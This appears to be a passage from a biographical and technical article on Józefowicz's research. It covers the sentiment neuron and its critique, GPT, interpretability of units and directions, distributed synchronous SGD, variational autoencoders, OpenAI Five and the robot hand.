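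This happens because using the network's final state gives the last words too much influence. When Donnelly and Roegiest instead averaged each unit over the whole text, Treebank accuracy stayed at about 89 per cent with either word added, but accuracy on unaltered sentences fell to 88.03 per cent. These tests used all the units, so the weakness isn't limited to the sentiment neuron. It is consistent with the 2017 paper's observations about long documents.

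### Sufficient, necessary or causal?

The critique and the original paper conflict less than they seem to, because they partly test different claims.

The finding mostly holds up as a claim that the neuron alone is enough to tell good reviews from bad, but the strength of the evidence depends on the dataset. Donnelly and Roegiest found that using only the neuron produced about 11 per cent more errors than using all units on IMDB, and 39 per cent more on the Treebank. The 2017 paper reported the single-unit score only for IMDB, the most favourable of the four datasets.

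The deletion results show that classification does not require the unit, but they don't show whether the language model depends on it. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit only from the values they gave the classifier, after the network had processed the text. During processing, the unit still fed into all the other units at every step, so some of their information about sentiment may have come from it. Researchers could test the model's dependence on the unit by holding it at its average value while the model runs and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Neither team reported such a test.

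The claim that the unit is causal rests on the generated reviews. They are good evidence that changing the unit's value changes the text the model generates, which a classifier's accuracy can't show. But without a count of how often the change had the intended effect, the size of the effect is unknown. Holding the unit at an extreme value for an entire review may also put the network in a state it never reaches when processing ordinary text.

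### The step to GPT

In June 2018 OpenAI introduced GPT, the first of the models that led to ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it had developed the approach "following our sentiment neuron work". It also credited other research, including *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, which had already trained an LSTM on unlabelled text and then adapted it to a task with labels.

The GPT paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, kept the idea of learning by predicting the next piece of text, but used a transformer instead of a recurrent network and word pieces instead of bytes. The 2017 team had left their network fixed and trained a classifier on top, whereas GPT's developers adjusted the whole model for each task, which is called fine-tuning.

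The researchers also trained GPT on about 7,000 unpublished books, including romance and fantasy. The 2017 team had written that it was unrealistic to expect a model trained on such books to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. After fine-tuning, GPT scored 91.3 per cent on the Treebank. Without fine-tuning, it scored about 80 per cent when the researchers added "very" to the end of each sentence and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. The mismatch between novels and reviews was evidently less of an obstacle than the 2017 team had supposed.

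GPT scored 91.3 per cent on sentiment, below the 93.2 per cent already reached by a sparse multiplicative LSTM, a descendant of the 2017 model. GPT's strength was its range, with new records on nine of twelve tasks, including question answering and choosing the right ending for a story. When the developers replaced the transformer with an LSTM, the average score across eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 69.1, but sentiment accuracy fell only to 90.5. Skipping the training on books had a much larger effect on sentiment accuracy, lowering it to 84.0.

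In a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever called the 2017 result the precursor to GPT-1 and very influential in OpenAI's thinking. He credited Radford in particular with many of the advances.

Sutskever believed that a program can compress data very well only by discovering what lies behind them, and he said that the sentiment neuron had validated this. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely characters need only short codes. At 1.12 bits per byte, the review model could in principle shrink its text to about a seventh of the original size. The 2018 announcement supports his account of the influence. But the neuron is only one piece of evidence for the theory, and a favourable one, because whether a customer liked the product shapes the wording of a review more directly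 than almost anything else.

### Single units and directions

Researchers kept finding single units with a clear meaning. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that Radford had developed to match images with text. They found a "Spider-Man" neuron and others for emotions.

Many neurons are harder to describe. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) explains that one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, because models represent a vast number of concepts as combinations of neurons. For example, one neuron in Google's small Gemma 3 model responds to both web page styling code and conversational prose. The method in *DUNE* (2026) splits this neuron into 24 parts, and those the researchers inspected had more specific patterns.

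The 2017 study's closest successor on sentiment is *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, in which Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) examined the transformer families GPT-2 and Pythia. They searched the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results, for a direction rather than a single unit. A direction is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the list, and the sentiment neuron is the special case in which every weight but one is zero.

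Five methods, applied to simple sentences about films, found similar directions, each involving many units. This is to be expected if the 2017 guess about gates is right, because an LSTM's gates act on each cell separately, while nothing in the design of the residual stream favours one unit over a mixture of several.

Tigges and colleagues also removed the sentiment direction while the model was running, a test nobody had done on the sentiment neuron. On film-review sentences that the largest Pythia model in the study had classified correctly, removing the direction at every word and every layer reduced accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent. Removing random directions changed it by less than 1 per cent. Since guessing would score 50 per cent, the model had lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. The model was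 evidently storing a summary of each phrase at the punctuation, much as the sentiment neuron had shifted at the ends of phrases.

OpenAI's general claim therefore holds up in part. Networks that learn to predict text tend to represent sentiment in a simple form that people can find and manipulate, but not necessarily in a single unit.

Researchers still study individual units. Parts of a transformer outside the residual stream process each unit separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched those parts for the units that make a verb agree with its subject. In Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, about 200 units reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly when the researchers fixed all the others at their average values. This description is as compact as the best ones from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained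 to separate a model's activity into cleaner features.

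## What else did he work on, and what is known of him after 2019?

Józefowicz also contributed to Google's TensorFlow library, several generative models, and a method for training one network on many machines. He worked on two large OpenAI projects as well, a system that plays the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand. He was usually one of many authors. The Dota 2 paper is unusually clear about who did what, and credits him and Greg Brockman with starting the team. His publication record ends in 2020, and it is unclear where he has worked since.

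### TensorFlow and training on many machines

*TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) presents a library in which users describe a computation as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and arrays of numbers flow along the edges. The software estimates which processor would finish each node soonest, assigns the node to it, and adds the steps that copy data between processors. It also works backwards through the graph to compute gradients, which users would otherwise have to derive by hand. The same description can run on a phone or on hundreds of machines. Józefowicz is 17th of 40 authors, but the list is alphabetical, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

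His other paper on large-scale training deals with a problem in training one network on many machines. Each machine, or worker, computes a gradient from its own batch of examples and sends it to the servers that store the weights. In asynchronous training, a common method at the time, the servers apply each gradient as soon as it arrives. No worker has to wait for the others, but they change the weights while it computes its gradient, so the gradient is out of date when it reaches the servers.

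Chen, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, measured the delay with 40 workers training an image classifier. On average, gradients arrived about 15 updates late for the top layer and 39 for the bottom layer. To test the effect of delay, they trained a small network on handwritten digits using deliberately old gradients. Its error rate rose from 0.36 per cent to 0.79 per cent when the gradients were 50 updates old on average.

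The alternative is to wait for every worker and average the results. All the gradients then apply to the current weights, but each step takes as long as the slowest machine. In a test with 100 workers, 98 gradients arrived within two seconds in 80 per cent of steps, but all 100 did so in only 30 per cent. The longest wait was 310 seconds.

Chen and colleagues therefore added a few spare workers. The servers update the model once they have enough gradients and discard the late ones. This wastes a little computation but avoids both stale gradients and the longest waits. Discarding too many would make the average noisier and training longer. For 100 machines, they estimated that training would be fastest if the servers used the first 96 gradients and ignored the last four.

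On ImageNet, a large image classification dataset, this method was about half a percentage point more accurate than asynchronous training. It finished 18 hours sooner with 212 workers but three hours later with 53. With PixelCNN, a model that generates images, asynchronous training on 8 or 16 workers gave worse results than training on a single machine.

Józefowicz is the last of five authors on *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* and the only one who gave OpenAI as his affiliation. He was also last of four on the first version (2016), after Chen, Monga and Bengio. According to *Dynamic backup workers for parallel machine learning* (2020), TensorFlow 1.x implements one form of the paper's backup-worker idea.

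### Generative models

A generative model learns to produce new data that resemble its training examples. Several of Józefowicz's papers concern the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each item into a short list of numbers, called a code, and then reconstructs the item from it. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the item, z is a code, and q(z | x) is the distribution of codes that the network assigns to x. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the distance between q(z | x) and a standard bell-shaped distribution p(z). This packs the codes closely together, so a code drawn at random should also produce a plausible item.

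*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) applied this to sentences, with Józefowicz as fifth of six authors. In an ordinary autoencoder, the codes between two real sentences can produce nonsense such as "horses are to buy any groceries". The variational version was hard to train, because the LSTM that wrote the sentences could predict each word from the previous ones without using the code. The researchers got the network to use the code by introducing the penalty gradually and hiding some of the previous words. It was then slightly worse than a plain recurrent network at ordinary language modelling, but better when neither model was given any previous words, with a perplexity of 380 compared with over 600.

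Józefowicz was third of six authors, with an OpenAI address, on *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (Kingma, Salimans and colleagues, 2016), a paper about the distribution q. Most variational autoencoders use a bell-shaped q in which each number in the code varies independently, which is often too simple. The paper's method passes a simple distribution through a chain of reversible steps. At each step, a neural network adjusts every number based on those before it. On natural images, the model was competitive with models that generate a picture one piece at a time, and it produced images much faster.

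dblp also lists *LFADS* (2016), on which Józefowicz was second of four authors. Like his 2014 contest entry, it concerns recordings of neurons. The method treats the noisy firing of a group of neurons as the output of a recurrent network, and infers the smoother activity underneath.

He was second of six authors on a more speculative paper about learning without labelled examples. Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning*, start from the observation that one can partly judge a speech recogniser without knowing what anyone said, by checking whether its transcripts read like real language. They proposed training a network F so that its predictions, taken together, have the same distribution as real labels:

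distribution of F(x) = distribution of y

A perfect classifier meets this condition, but some bad ones may too. The condition is most informative when there are many possible outputs and they are highly structured, as sentences are.

To test the idea, the researchers replaced each letter in *The Origin of Species* with a digit, and each digit with a picture of a handwritten one. A classifier had to identify the digits without being told which picture matched which digit. The researchers trained a second network to distinguish runs of 20 predictions from runs of 20 real digits, and trained the classifier to make the two harder to tell apart. The method still needed some labelled pictures. The error rate was 4.7 per cent with four of them, but 72 per cent with only two.

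The approach also needs two closely matched sources of data. A related network solved a cipher that replaced words with arbitrary symbols, but it failed to match English words with Spanish ones when the texts came from different books. Two years later, in the sentiment neuron work, Józefowicz and Sutskever returned to unlabelled data with the much simpler task of predicting the next character.

### Dota 2

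In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their team's units and buildings. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and, through training, becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to rewards.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) write in the contributions statement of *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Brockman and Józefowicz "kickstarted the team". They also list Józefowicz among 16 people who developed the training system for one-against-one games. This work included the software connection to the game, the first Dota agent and early tests of larger training batches, but they don't say which of these he worked on. They don't list him among the people who built the five-player system, set the research direction or wrote the paper. He is 11th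 of 25 authors, who are listed roughly alphabetically.

OpenAI began collecting recordings of expert games in November 2016, so the team probably started around then. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) dates the first learning results to 1 March 2017. The program improved by playing against itself, with rewards for winning and for simpler measures such as health. It first beat a weak human tester in early June. On 11 August it beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 at The International, the game's main tournament.

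Visitors at a side event still found several ways to beat it over more than 1,000 games. One was to lure its computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player around the map until its tower fell.

The five-player system, OpenAI Five, used a single-layer LSTM with 4,096 units, as many as the sentiment neuron network. The LSTM contained 84 per cent of the model's 159 million weights. A separate copy of the model controlled each of the five heroes and kept its own state, which could retain information about parts of the game no longer in view. Every 0.133 seconds, the network took in about 16,000 values and chose one of at least 8,000 actions.

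A game lasts around 20,000 such steps, but training traced errors back through only 16 of them, or about two seconds of play. To credit moves that paid off much later, the network also estimated the rewards still to come. How far ahead those rewards counted depended on a discount factor γ, the weight given to a reward one step later:

horizon = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ)

The horizon is calculated in the same way as the span of a forget gate. With γ at 0.9993, it is about three minutes. Extending it to between six and twelve minutes improved an already skilled agent.

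Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019 and used up to 1,536 graphics processors to compute gradients. By the final match it had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, each equal to a million billion operations per second for a day. The processors averaged their gradients at every step, as in synchronous training, but the machines playing the games ran independently. Old data again caused problems, and training slowed significantly when the games came from a network about eight versions out of date.

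On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, becoming the first AI system to defeat the world champions of an esport. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, although the human players abandoned more than two fifths of the games it won. The matches allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI Five bought items according to hand-written rules.

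The team had modified the network more than 20 times during training so that they could keep training it after changes to the game or the code. This saved time but limited the final result. A new network trained from scratch with the final settings needed about a fifth of the computation and beat OpenAI Five in over 98 per cent of games.

### The robot hand

Berner and colleagues tested few of their design choices by removing them, so their results give little indication of how much the LSTM's memory mattered. The robot hand project provides better evidence. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a network to turn a block to a target orientation in a five-fingered robot hand. Each time the block reached its target, a new one appeared, until the hand dropped the block, time ran out or the hand had reached 50 targets.

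The network learned entirely in simulation because practice on the real hand would have been too slow. No simulation matched the hand exactly, so the researchers randomly varied the friction, weights, delays and many other properties from one trial to the next. They hoped that a network that could cope with all these variations would also cope with the real hand.

Memory helps because a single observation doesn't show how heavy the block is or how quickly a finger responds. A network with memory can infer these as the hand moves the block, and adjust. After five seconds, the researchers could predict from the LSTM's state, with 80 per cent accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. When they removed the random variation, a network without memory did as well in simulation as the LSTM.

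They used the same training code as OpenAI Five and the same algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. It increases

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

Here A measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and r is its new probability divided by its old one. Clipping r removes the incentive to change the probability by more than about 20 per cent at a time, which helps keep training stable. With 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors, the network gathered about 100 years of simulated experience in 50 hours. Without the random variation, it reached the same performance in simulation after only three years of experience.

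The table shows the number of targets reached in ten trials on the real hand. Motion-capture markers tracked the object except where the table lists cameras.

| Version | Median | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 13 | 50 | 1 |
| Full system, cameras track the block | 11.5 | 46 | 1 |
| Full system, wrist joint locked | 28.5 | 50 | 9 |
| Octagonal prism instead of a block | 5 | 27 | 1 |
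| Control network without memory | 3.5 | 15 | 0 |
| No variation in physical properties | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| No random variation at all | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Memory and random variation both made a large difference, but the results varied greatly between trials, and the researchers tested the networks with and without memory at different times on a robot that often broke. The system performed much better in simulation, where the median was 50.

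Józefowicz is fourth of 16 authors, again in alphabetical order, and the paper has no statement of contributions. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Learning dexterity* (2018), puts him 13th in a differently ordered list and does not mention his role either.

### After 2019

The latest new research that clearly involved him is the robot hand work of 2018. That paper first appeared in August 2018, and its 2020 journal version is his last entry in dblp. The Dota 2 paper came out in December 2019, but it credits him with work from the early part of the project, which led to the 2017 match.

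That does not establish when he left OpenAI. *Solving Rubik's Cube*, OpenAI's 2019 follow-up to the first hand paper, reports that the robot solved the puzzle in 60 per cent of attempts. It does not list him as an author, but it also does not list five of his co-authors on the first paper, two of whom, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, were working on OpenAI Five. He could also have continued in research without publishing.

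His views on AI safety, risk and regulation are also unclear. Brockman's note welcoming him covers only Józefowicz's background and results. *Learning dexterity* ends with the company's plan for progress "towards safe artificial general intelligence", but it is a company announcement with a shared byline, so it is not evidence of his own opinion.
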